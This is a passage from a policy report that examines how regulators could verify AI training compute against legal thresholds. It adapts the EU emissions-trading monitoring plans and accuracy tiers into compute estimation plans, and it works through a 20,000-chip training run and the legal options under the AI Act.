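Suppose a law copied the emissions system and required accuracy of 30 percent up to 10^25 FLOP, 10 percent from there to 10^26, and 5 percent above that. An alternative would be to require whatever accuracy is needed to place the model on one side of the line. A law could also accept a coarse estimate with a 30 percent margin and treat the top of the range as the true value. For four models, the results would be:

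| Best estimate (FLOP) | Accuracy by size | Accuracy by closeness | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 30%: below | 400%: below | 2.6 × 10^24: below |
| 8 × 10^24 | 30%: in doubt | 25%: below | 1.04 × 10^25: treated as above |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 10%: above | 16%: above | 1.56 × 10^25: above |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5%: above | 98%: above | 6.5 × 10^26: above |

If required accuracy follows size, most of the measurement effort goes to the wrong models. The developer of the largest model would have to measure utilisation very carefully and settle details such as how to count attention, although nobody doubts that the model is above the threshold. The developer of the 8 × 10^24 model could report its compute with 30 percent uncertainty, which would leave the authority unsure whether that model is above the threshold.

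Under this rule, a developer could understate its total to get into a less demanding class. An emissions authority can usually classify a plant by its verified emissions over several years, but a developer trains each model only once, so there is no such record for a model.

If required accuracy depended on closeness to the threshold, most developers would have almost no extra work. Each would make a rough estimate and refine it only if it fell near the threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something similar. As Heim points out, its ecological risk assessments first check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and move to a more thorough assessment only if it does.

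This rule is harder to game than a simple comparison of the reported figure with the threshold. Under a simple comparison, a developer whose true total was 1.29 × 10^25 could report 9.93 × 10^24, stay within the 30 percent margin and be treated as below the threshold. Under the closeness rule, that estimate would be in the doubtful range and the developer would have to refine it. If a model's true total is above 10^25, an estimate within the margin cannot be below 7.7 × 10^24, so the developer could avoid refinement only by submitting a false figure, not just a favourable one.

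But the required accuracy becomes impossible to achieve very close to the threshold. If no method is accurate to better than 5 percent, a developer cannot establish whether a model estimated at 9.9 × 10^24 is above or below the threshold, so the law needs a default for such cases.

The upper-bound rule gives developers a reason to measure more accurately. It resembles the conservative estimate that an operator must use when its meter breaks. With a 30 percent margin, the rule lowers the effective threshold from 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^24. Legislators who thought this too strict could raise the nominal threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The developer of the 8 × 10^24 model could accept the duties, or avoid them by showing that its estimate is accurate to within 25 percent. It would compare the cost of better measurement with the cost of the duties, and it knows both costs better than the authority does.

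A developer would then be tempted to overstate its accuracy, for example by claiming a margin of 20 percent when 30 is realistic. The authority could set a margin for each method, much as the Commission publishes cautious uncertainty values for common types of meter.

The simplest upper bound assumes that the chips ran at peak speed the whole time, so the developer needs to know only how many chips it used and for how long. An H100 would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations at its official 16-bit speed, or 1.4 million at its 8-bit speed. A developer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100 hours is therefore below the 10^25 threshold, whatever it did with them. For Llama 3.1 405B, however, even the 16-bit speed gives an upper bound of 1.1 × 10^26, which would put the model above California's threshold. Meta would have to document its utilisation to show that the true figure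 was less than half the upper bound.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a treaty that limits the size of training runs. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would verify parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the work on computers both sides trust. The operator would then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors would have to account for about 93.5 percent of those chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at the 8-bit speed.

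This argument doesn't account for developers who can spread a run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips, doing the work of one with 100,000. Each site might have too few unverified hours for a violation, even if the combined total was enough for one. The authority would therefore need a total for the developer, or for the country, as well as for each building. Their report assumes that governments with large resources may try to cheat. A company reporting to its own regulator would probably find such cheating harder to hide.

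Under any of the three rules, a developer could also leave work out. Casper and colleagues note that a developer could exploit their exemption for open resources by releasing a half-finished model openly and then excluding the compute used to make it. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, such as in the previous six months. They also recommend a separate threshold for development cost. This would help when a company buys another model's outputs, since it may not know how much compute they required but will have the invoices.

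The upper-bound rule seems best for a single threshold, as long as developers may submit a more accurate estimate. It would lead to much the same measurements as the closeness rule, because only developers near the threshold would have a reason to pay for better ones. It also puts the burden of any remaining uncertainty on the developer, who holds the records.

### How much precision the line deserves

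There is also a case for not worrying much about accuracy near the threshold. Heim considers the exact details of the measurement method "not critical" because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest runs would take a little over five months to pass through the range where a 30 percent measurement error leaves it unclear whether they are above the threshold.

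Other influences on a model's abilities are much larger than 30 percent. Heim cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers can also use more compute during inference, when the model answers a question. According to research cited in Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), multiplying inference compute by ten often improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by three to ten. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Current techniques often stop helping well before that point, but Ord expects developers to keep raising the limit.

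Knowing whether a model used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore helps very little in judging how dangerous it is. The main reason to measure carefully near a threshold is fairness, since two companies that did the same training should have the same duties. Fairness matters, but it doesn't justify an elaborate measurement system. A mistake near the AI Act's threshold can also be corrected, because the Commission can reclassify the model.

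A small developer might object that the upper-bound rule gives it duties that legislators meant to spare it. By the rough count above, about six models would be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 at the end of 2026, and some of their developers could avoid those duties by measuring more accurately. The objection would be stronger if the margin were a factor of three, because the effective threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^24.

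### Uses for which size matters

The case for stricter accuracy at larger sizes is stronger when a law uses compute for more than one yes-or-no decision. If duties rose in steps, for example, each step would have a range around it where it was unclear which duties applied. With steps a factor of ten apart and a 30 percent margin, these ranges would cover about 27 percent of each band on a logarithmic scale. With steps a factor of two apart, they would cover 89 percent, and with steps less than 1.86 apart, every estimate would leave some doubt.

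Many small steps would therefore require good measurement from everyone, but not necessarily a smaller percentage error from larger developers. Requiring a smaller error from them would make sense if mistakes at the higher steps did more harm. They probably would, since Heim argues that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds.

The steps proposed so far are far apart. Ord suggests that one way to keep compute thresholds workable might be to combine a threshold at 10^26 with a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference compute. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Much of the added uncertainty would be about whether a model had received that kind of training, which a better compute estimate can't resolve. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and they suggest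 that governments could reduce the burden on less risky models or exclude some of them.

Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds that move with the largest model, such as a rule covering every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

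If the threshold moves with the largest model's compute, the accuracy of that model's estimate affects everyone. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, give or take 30 percent, the threshold could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading developer would also have a reason to overstate its total, because that would raise the threshold and might exempt its smaller models. These are good reasons to measure the largest model very carefully, but they apply to only one model at a time.

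A fee on each operation would come closest to the emissions system, although none of the laws described above includes one. Heim estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. If a government charged 1 percent of that rate, a developer would owe $3.5 million for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations and $70,000 for a run of 10^25. Because the fee would put a price on compute, the emissions formula for unreasonable costs could apply. Under that formula, narrowing the margin from 30 to 10 percent would be worth $700,000 for the larger run and $14,000 for the smaller one.

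Size would also matter under a cap on a company's or country's total training compute. A 10 percent error on a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is as large as five runs of 10^25 FLOP. The treaty limit that Scher and Thiergart discuss, by contrast, applies to each run separately, so only the runs that might exceed it need close attention.

A cap would give developers a strong reason to describe training as something else. Kumar and Manning assume that only 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training released models. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work, so developers could relabel a lot of training as one of these uses.

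A more immediate use is public statistics, which governments need to predict how many models their laws will cover. Kumar and Manning had to rely on a public database of notable models. For 2023 it lists a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, of which Google's Gemini Ultra accounts for about 5 × 10^25. A 30 percent error in the figure for Gemini Ultra would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the combined compute of all the listed models that each used less than a tenth as much as Gemini Ultra. A statistics office with a limited budget should therefore check the largest models first.

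## A compute estimation plan worked through

According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, an emissions operator needs the competent authority to approve its monitoring plan before the monitoring period starts, and an industrial plant's plan is part of its emissions permit. A compute estimation plan would be the AI counterpart, in which a developer sets out, before training a model, how it will count the operations. Most parts of a monitoring plan have a fairly obvious equivalent, but it is harder to account for the fact that a training run lasts only months and can grow well beyond its planned size, so the developer may need to change the plan during the run.

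### Earlier proposals

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an authority to approve a developer's estimation method before training, or for AI rules that copy the emissions tiers. The plan and accuracy classes below are therefore only an illustration, though several of their parts come from earlier work.

The 2025 study by Heim and colleagues comes closest to a compute estimation plan. They recommend that a developer notify the authority once it has decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training begins. The developer would report again when training is complete, and a third time when the model is final. The first notification would cover the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned training times, and the estimation method with its assumptions. Developers would report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based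 estimate. The authority would use this information to check the developer's figure, but it would not approve the method, and the accuracy it expected would not depend on the size of the model.

Developers in the EU already have to do part of this. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells them to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. If the estimate is lower, the developer should keep tracking the model's compute during training and afterwards. A developer that notifies the Commission doesn't have to wait for an answer, and it can choose a different estimation method later.

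Proposals for advance approval usually concern the training run itself. *Article IV*, part of a draft international treaty on AI, provides for an international agency with the power to approve training runs, and exempts those below 10^22 FLOP. An authority that approved a compute estimation plan would decide only how the developer estimates its compute, not whether it may train the model.

### From monitoring plan to compute plan

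| Monitoring plan | Compute estimation plan |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the installation | What counts as one model |
| Source streams | Stages of training, including the generation of synthetic data |
| Meters | Job logs, chip counters and cloud bills |
| Tiers | Margins of error |
| Changes to the plant or its fuels | Changes during training |
| Procedures for checking data and keeping the list of sources complete | The same procedures, for the list of stages |

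A model's boundary is harder to identify than a plant's, which an inspector can usually find on a map. The Commission starts a model's lifecycle at the main pre-training run and treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model. This settles many cases, but not all. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and makes five products from it, spending another 10^25 FLOP on each. Each product has used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the whole family has used 1.12 × 10^26. The larger figure seems to fit the Commission's broad definition better, although no single product used that much compute. The plan would have to state which figure the developer will report.

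The annex to the guidelines supplies most of the list of stages. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100. It can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- testing the model;
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something;
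- training the separate models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- training a parent model used in distillation.

The last item, the parent model's compute, matters a lot for small models. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as including it, but the annex lists it among the things a developer need not count. Under the annex's wording, the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would total 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4.4 × 10^25, putting it below the threshold for systemic risk. Careful readers can interpret this published rule very differently, which is a good reason to agree on the list before training.

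The rules could treat small stages like small source streams. If the percentage thresholds for emissions also applied to compute, a developer could make a cautious estimate for stages that together account for less than 2 percent of the total. A short round of fine-tuning would usually qualify.

Compute accounting, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls it, is the nearest thing to a meter. A cloud company multiplies the time each of a customer's chips was in use by how heavily it was used and by its peak speed, then adds up the results. The total is an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. To separate the runs, the developer needs job logs, in which a cluster's scheduling software records which chips worked on which task and for how long.

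Chip counters need a correction, because they include the repeated calculations that save memory, and the Commission leaves those out.

A developer that rents its chips could also use the cloud company's records, much as a power station can use its gas supplier's meter. Heim and colleagues warn that these records are a weaker check when the developer and the cloud company have close ties or are the same company. The emissions rules address a similar problem by allowing invoices only from independent suppliers.

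The emissions rules also require approval for significant changes to a plan, such as a new fuel or a different tier. The authority can let the operator report minor changes together at the end of the year. For a training run, adding a stage, moving to another cluster or changing the number format would be significant, while replacing broken chips or continuing for a few more days would be minor. If a developer switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers but still multiplied its utilisation by the 16-bit peak speed, it would count only about half of the operations from then on.

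### Three illustrative classes

Suppose the authority set these requirements:

| Class | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 10^23 | One estimation method | 30% |
| 2 | From 10^25 | Both methods | 20% |
| 3 | From 10^26 | Job-level logs | 10% |

The upper two boundaries match thresholds in existing laws. The lowest boundary and the 30 percent margin come from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The other two margins are round numbers that a developer with good records should be able to meet. All three margins would be 95 percent confidence ranges, as in the emissions rules.

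Like the emissions system, these classes require more accuracy for larger models, even though accuracy matters most near a threshold. A developer would therefore use the top of the estimate's error margin to decide a model's class. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 30 percent, could have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would belong in class 2 until its developer produced a better estimate.

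Class 3 requires a log for each job rather than each chip. Heim and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so individual chip logs would be unwieldy. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have a failure every two and a half hours, or more than 860 in a 90-day run. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators accept combined figures for chip use, utilisation and running time. A job log with those figures for each stage would usually satisfy an auditor, as long as the developer kept the underlying data in case of a dispute.

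### A run on 20,000 chips

A developer plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the developer expects a utilisation of 40 percent:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This puts the run in class 2, so the developer needs a second estimate. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters that will train on 24 trillion tokens, the simple architecture formula gives about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware estimate is 8 percent higher, which is close enough not to raise questions. The developer should base the utilisation figure in the hardware estimate on measured chip activity, not on tokens processed, or the two estimates will share errors.

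At this point both estimates are forecasts. Suppose the number of chips is uncertain by 1 percent, the running time by 10 percent and the utilisation by 15 percent. If these errors are independent, the hardware estimate is uncertain by about 18 percent, which is within the 20 percent margin for class 2. Even if the total were 20 percent higher, it would be only 7.5 × 10^25, so there is no doubt about the class.

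An emissions operator doesn't have to forecast anything so precisely. Its monitoring plan fixes a method, and the tiers apply to what it measures during the year. The compute margins should likewise apply to the final figure. The forecast only has to be good enough to choose the right class.

A plant's monitoring plan also stays in use for years, while this run will be over in three months, so it would be wasteful to approve a complete plan for every model. A developer could instead file one standing plan covering its clusters, software and counting rules, then add a short sheet for each run with the forecast and anything unusual. The authority might have four weeks to object to the sheet, after which the developer could begin. That would fit the three to four weeks' notice that Heim and colleagues recommend.

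### When reinforcement learning changes the class

After pre-training, the developer begins reinforcement learning and means to continue for as long as the model keeps improving. It uses the same chips, but at a utilisation of 25 percent, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. By the time it stops, 94 days later, this stage has added 65 percent to the original total:

6.2 × 10^25 × 1.65 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

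The developer can move into class 3 before its best estimate reaches 10^26. With a 20 percent margin, the top of its range passes 10^26 when its best estimate passes 8.3 × 10^25. That happens about 49 days into reinforcement learning, when this stage has added only 34 percent.

| Day | Event | What the developer files |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | The developer settles the plan for pre-training | Run sheet with both estimates, class 2 |
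| 0 | Pre-training starts | Nothing |
| 90 | Pre-training ends and reinforcement learning starts | Measured total so far; a change to the plan, filed in advance, that adds the new stage |
| 139 | The best estimate passes 8.3 × 10^25 | Notice of the move to class 3, within two weeks |
| 184 | Reinforcement learning ends | Final total of 1.03 × 10^26, with a summary of the job logs |
| Later | The developer updates the released model | A new total, if the update is large enough to matter |

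If the developer had decided on day 80 to do this much reinforcement learning, it would have known that the model would reach class 3 and should have reported it then. The AI Act's duty to notify the Commission works the same way.

The records from the first 139 days might not meet the new standard. If the developer knows the compute used in those days only to within 20 percent and the rest to within 10 percent, the total is uncertain by about 16 percent, assuming independent errors. To bring that uncertainty down to 10 percent, the developer would have to show that the earlier figure was accurate to within about 12 percent.

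It could probably do so if it had kept the raw logs. If it knew the number of chips and the running time to within 1 percent each, and utilisation to within 5 percent, its estimate for the earlier part would be uncertain by only about 5 percent. But if it had deleted the logs and kept only a monthly average, nobody could recover the detail. The authority should therefore require class 2 developers to keep their job logs from the first day, even though their estimates don't have to use them. Storing logs costs very little compared with running 20,000 chips.

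Emissions operators already follow similar rules. They must keep their monitoring data for at least ten years and record each change to the plan and the date from which it applied. If an operator isn't sure whether a change needs approval, Article 16 of the monitoring regulation requires it to use the old and new plans in parallel and keep both sets of results. A developer in the same position could calculate its total both ways until the authority replied.

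Even with a 10 percent margin, it is unclear whether this model used more than 10^26 FLOP, since the true total could be anywhere from 0.92 to 1.13 × 10^26. The counting rule could matter just as much, because the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning also uses compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train this scoring model, but its general rule of counting everything that contributes to the main model's capabilities seems to cover running it. If running it took 10 percent of the reinforcement learning compute, excluding that share would lower the total from 1.03 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP.

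Because of its margin, the developer would be in class 3 under either total, but the two totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold in California and New York. A developer that chose its counting rule on day 184 would know which total it preferred, while on day −28 it probably wouldn't. This may be the best reason to ask for the method in advance.

### A substitute for the allowance price

Some developers would say they can't meet the margin at a reasonable cost. Under the emissions rules, a company has to support such a claim with evidence, and the Commission provides a tool for the calculation, according to the Irish EPA's *Principles of Monitoring and Reporting by ETS2 Regulated Entities*. The tool needs a price for each tonne, and a computing operation has no equivalent price. An authority could try three substitutes.

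A regulator could use the cost of compute to value better accuracy. At Heim's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, reducing the uncertainty in the final figure in the example from 20 to 10 percent would be worth $7.2 million. That is far too much, because the cost of compute has little to do with the harm from a wrong figure. An operator that underreports its emissions keeps allowances that it should have surrendered, whereas a developer that underreports its compute has already paid for the chips.

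It could cap spending on measurement at a fixed share of the training cost. A cap of 0.1 percent would be about $72,000 for this model and $7,000 for one trained with 10^25 FLOP. The cap would be easy to apply, but the percentage would be arbitrary.

The authority could also value the correct classification directly:

benefit = reduction in the chance of a wrong classification × cost of a wrong classification

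If errors follow a bell curve and the estimate is 1.03 × 10^26 with a 20 percent margin, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true total is below the 10^26 threshold. With a 10 percent margin, the chance falls to 31 percent. If a wrong classification costs $2 million, narrowing the margin is worth roughly $190,000. At the end of pre-training, when the estimate was 6.2 × 10^25, the same improvement would have been worth almost nothing because the total was far below the threshold.

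This last formula is the best in principle, since it directs spending to the cases where accuracy could change a decision. But somebody would have to put a price on failing to notice a dangerous model, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. A fixed share of the training cost is probably good enough. Heim and colleagues point out that large developers already keep careful accounts of their compute spending, so few should need to buy much. They are more likely to object to delays and to revealing trade secrets, and a price per operation doesn't measure either.

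### The legal route in the EU

Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts that "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" for developers' technical documentation, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*. It specifically mentions the computational resources used for training and the energy consumed. A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission writes under a power in an existing law. Under the AI Act, it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

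The Commission could use this power to turn the annex to its guidelines into binding rules on what to count, to require two methods, and to define the margin of error properly. Accuracy classes might fit too, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires developers to provide the documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

The power concerns documentation. It is less clear whether it also covers the compute threshold and the duty to notify the Commission, which are in Articles 51 and 52. A developer might have a legal argument for calculating one figure for its documentation and another for its notification, though it would find this awkward.

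Prior approval is even more doubtful, because a power to prescribe calculation methods probably does not include a power to approve each company's plan. In the case about free emissions allowances, the EU's General Court refused to infer a power over individual plants from the Commission's power to set benchmarks. An approval system for compute would therefore probably require an amendment to the AI Act. Another amendment is possible, since Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with problems in implementing it, according to the European Parliament briefing.

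The Commission does not appear to have used Article 53(5) so far. Its work on measurement has concentrated on energy. In November 2024 an official said the Commission could put a method for measuring energy use in a delegated act once it had one (Euronews, 2024). However, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission listed energy reporting among the items it had "de-prioritised" for the year and gave priority to a review of the compute threshold.

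The work on energy has continued anyway. In April the Commission opened a consultation for a study on AI energy use, with a deadline of 15 May (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026). The Commission thinks a full picture requires data on computational resources and hardware as well as electricity (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*).

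A rule on energy could therefore produce much of the information that a rule on compute would need. Developers that don't know a model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. The same record of chips, hours and utilisation could be used to estimate both energy and compute.

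The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets binding rules for enforcing the Act. It is based on Articles 92 and 101 and covers model evaluations and fines, but not the calculation of compute.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act under Article 51, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* sets out. Heim and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. If the Commission did that, whether the model in the example was presumed to pose systemic risk would depend on its reinforcement learning, and whether to count the scoring model would matter in Europe too.

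### Approval, filing or a published standard

An authority doesn't have to approve methods in order to improve them. It could let developers file a plan without waiting for approval, or it could publish one method for everyone. The three options can be compared using the disputed compute of the scoring model:

| | Prior approval | Filing without approval | Published standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to count the scoring model | The authority, for each plan | The developer, before training | The body that writes the standard, for everyone |
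| When training can start | After approval, or when a deadline passes | As soon as the developer has filed | At any time |
| Work for the authority | Reading every plan | Reading the plans it has doubts about | Commissioning the standard and keeping it up to date |
| Main weakness | Delay | Developers may choose convenient methods that nobody reads | New training techniques may make it obsolete |

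Filing would be the smallest change from current practice in the EU. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP already have to describe their method when they notify the Commission. The Commission would only need to require them to keep to that method or explain any change. This would remove most of the temptation to choose a counting rule on day 184. It wouldn't make different companies' figures comparable, since one developer could openly include the scoring model while another openly left it out.

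A published standard would make the figures comparable, but it could take years. Under the AI Act, a developer is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission requested standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. As of that month, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself, but only after it has requested standards. A delegated act under Article 53(5) looks quicker than either route.

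Approval would need more staff, though perhaps not many if it covered only large models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow by 88 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, or 44 a year. If each plan took an official three weeks, the work would occupy about three people full-time. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit. Extending approval down to 10^23 FLOP would bring in far more models, and the authority would learn little about systemic risk from the extra work.

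The forecasts are also very uncertain. Heim and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007. An authority that promised to approve every plan within four weeks could receive far more plans than it could read in that time.

A sensible combination would be a binding rule on what compute to count, a requirement to file plans for models above 10^25 FLOP, and approval of plans only for models above 10^26 FLOP and for developers that want to depart from the published method. The binding rule should come first, because emissions officials can approve monitoring plans fairly routinely only when a regulation already lists the permitted methods, the tiers and the acceptable sources of default values. An official who had to approve a compute estimation plan today would have only non-binding guidelines to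 check it against.

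## Arguments for and against carrying the model over

The case for having an authority approve compute estimation plans rests on five premises:

1. Approving the method in advance stops a developer from choosing whichever method gives a convenient number.
2. The developer and the authority can put a limit on the error before training starts.
3. The authority can judge a plan in the time available.
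4. Training is stable enough for a plan to describe it.
5. Developers can disclose enough for approval without giving away their secrets.

Emissions trading more or less satisfies all five. Nobody seems to have published this argument about compute, so the premises are this report's own analysis, as are any objections or replies below without a named source. The argument also rests on the assumption that training compute is worth measuring, which some researchers doubt.

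### False inputs to an approved method

In the worked example, a developer could move its total above or below 10^26 FLOP by deciding, after training, whether to count the compute used to run its scoring model. An approved plan would remove that choice. Hooker (2024) warned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that laws specify FLOP so loosely that developers can easily exploit the gaps. She cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

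An approved method still gives a wrong total if the developer feeds it false inputs. China's carbon market had an official method, but in March 2022 the country's environment ministry named four consulting and testing firms for faults in the data they handled for the market, including forged laboratory reports and fake coal samples.

Approval can't prevent fraud, but it stops a dishonest developer from simply picking a favourable definition and defending it as reasonable. To under-report, someone has to alter the job logs and keep them consistent with other records. If the authority also treats the top of the error range as the true value, the amount hidden has to be fairly large. With a 10 percent margin, a developer whose true total is 1.03 × 10^26 would have to hide about 12 percent of it to get below the threshold, roughly the work of 2,300 of its 20,000 chips.

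Other evidence could expose a lie of that size. Casper and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds for cost and compute could act as failsafes for each other in case of error or fraud. A developer that rents its chips would also have invoices for the hidden hours. Employees may also report the lie. McNeil (2026) writes in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

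A developer that files nothing is a harder problem, because an unregistered power station is hard to miss, while a training run looks from the outside like any other work in a data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters. Plan approval would not catch a run spread over small, unmonitored ones. It restrains only companies that the authority already knows about, though for now these probably include most of those able to train at this scale.

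### Errors without a calibrated meter

An emissions operator that claims an uncertainty of 1.5 percent can rely on legal metrological control and calibration, but a developer reporting training compute has neither. Heim and Leonie Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standardised method for measuring training compute. The Commission has since listed what to count, but nobody certifies the counters inside chips or the software that writes job logs. A claim to be accurate to within 10 percent would therefore rest mainly on the developer's own word.

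An equivalent of calibration could still be built. The number of operations in certain calculations is known in advance, so an inspector could use them to check a chip's operation counter, as reference weights are used to check a scale. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations by the ordinary method. For n = 16,384, that is 8.8 × 10^12. A chip running at 600 trillion operations per second could repeat this a million times in about four hours, and its counter should then show 8.8 × 10^18. The inspector could run the test on a sample of chips at the start and end of training.

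The test would check the counters but wouldn't reveal whether the log left out some of the chips. The data centre's electricity meter, which is usually under legal metrological control already, could help detect such omissions. If 20,000 chips draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling, they will use about 60 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days. A developer that logged only 16,000 of them would have to explain why electricity use was 25 percent higher than the log implied. The meter couldn't show much more than that, because the energy per operation depends on the chip and the calculation.

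Some inputs would still be hard to bound, such as the compute behind queries to another company's closed model. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate it from context and the market value of compute, but the estimate could be several times too high or too low. The other company could state a figure on its invoice, as a gas supplier does, but would probably do so only if required by law.

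Developers can therefore probably bound the error beforehand, but only loosely. A developer with good records should easily keep the error within 30 percent and could probably keep it within 10. A limit of 1.5 percent would require the kind of testing system that governments have spent generations building for trade meters.

### Whether officials can judge plans in time

An AI developer may change clusters, number formats or training stages several times in a few months, so an official who needs a month to understand a plan could approve it after the developer has abandoned it. Few officials also have the necessary skills. Hooker described a severe shortage of government staff with technical experience in AI.

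The EU's AI Office, which would be the obvious authority, has struggled to recruit. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had a budget of €46.5 million in 2025, less than half the £100 million the UK's AI Safety Institute started with. The article also reports that at least two of the office's staff moved to the UK institute that year.

The AI Office has since grown. Before enforcement began in August 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil.

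Yet *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September and found that the office was still building the technical know-how it needed. If all 38 had newly joined the safety unit, it should have had more than 70 people by then. Perhaps many hadn't started yet, or they work in other units, or the Commission's figure includes people who were already there.

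The number of plans should at least be small if the authority approves only those for models above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 such models at the end of 2028, up from 24 at the end of 2026, or about 28 new ones a year. At three weeks per plan, approving them would take two officials working full time.

The developers would also have most of the plan ready. Heim and Koessler argue that AI companies already estimate their training compute carefully before a run, because a large one uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. For unusual cases, the AI Office could consult the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

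The Commission could afford two officials, but it might struggle to hire people with the right experience. Someone who can tell whether a utilisation of 40 percent is plausible for a new kind of model has probably worked on large training runs, and the companies filing the plans could pay that person far more than the Commission does. The safety unit also has to evaluate models and investigate incidents, and either task could take priority over the plans when the unit is busy.

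The four-week deadline in the worked example would limit the damage. An overloaded authority would delay nobody, and approval would in effect become filing.

### Training methods that change

Heim's advice shows how quickly a counting rule can become outdated. In 2024 he and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. In the cases they knew of, it never took more than about 14 percent, except for one small robotics model, so leaving it out made little difference. In their 2025 study, Heim and colleagues recommended counting reinforcement learning as well, and said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. A rule based on the 2024 advice would have missed almost two-fifths of the compute in the worked example.

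A plan is easier to adapt to such changes than a statute, because the developer can amend it and the authority needs to consider only that developer's case. The list of permitted methods would also need frequent revision. Casper and colleagues suggest that officials revisit standards every three to six months, which is much faster than the EU usually legislates but not unreasonable for a technical annex.

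Compute used after training is harder to account for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways capability now depends on how people deploy a model. They can use more compute on each answer, give the model tools and memory so that it acts as an agent, or compress it to run on ordinary computers.

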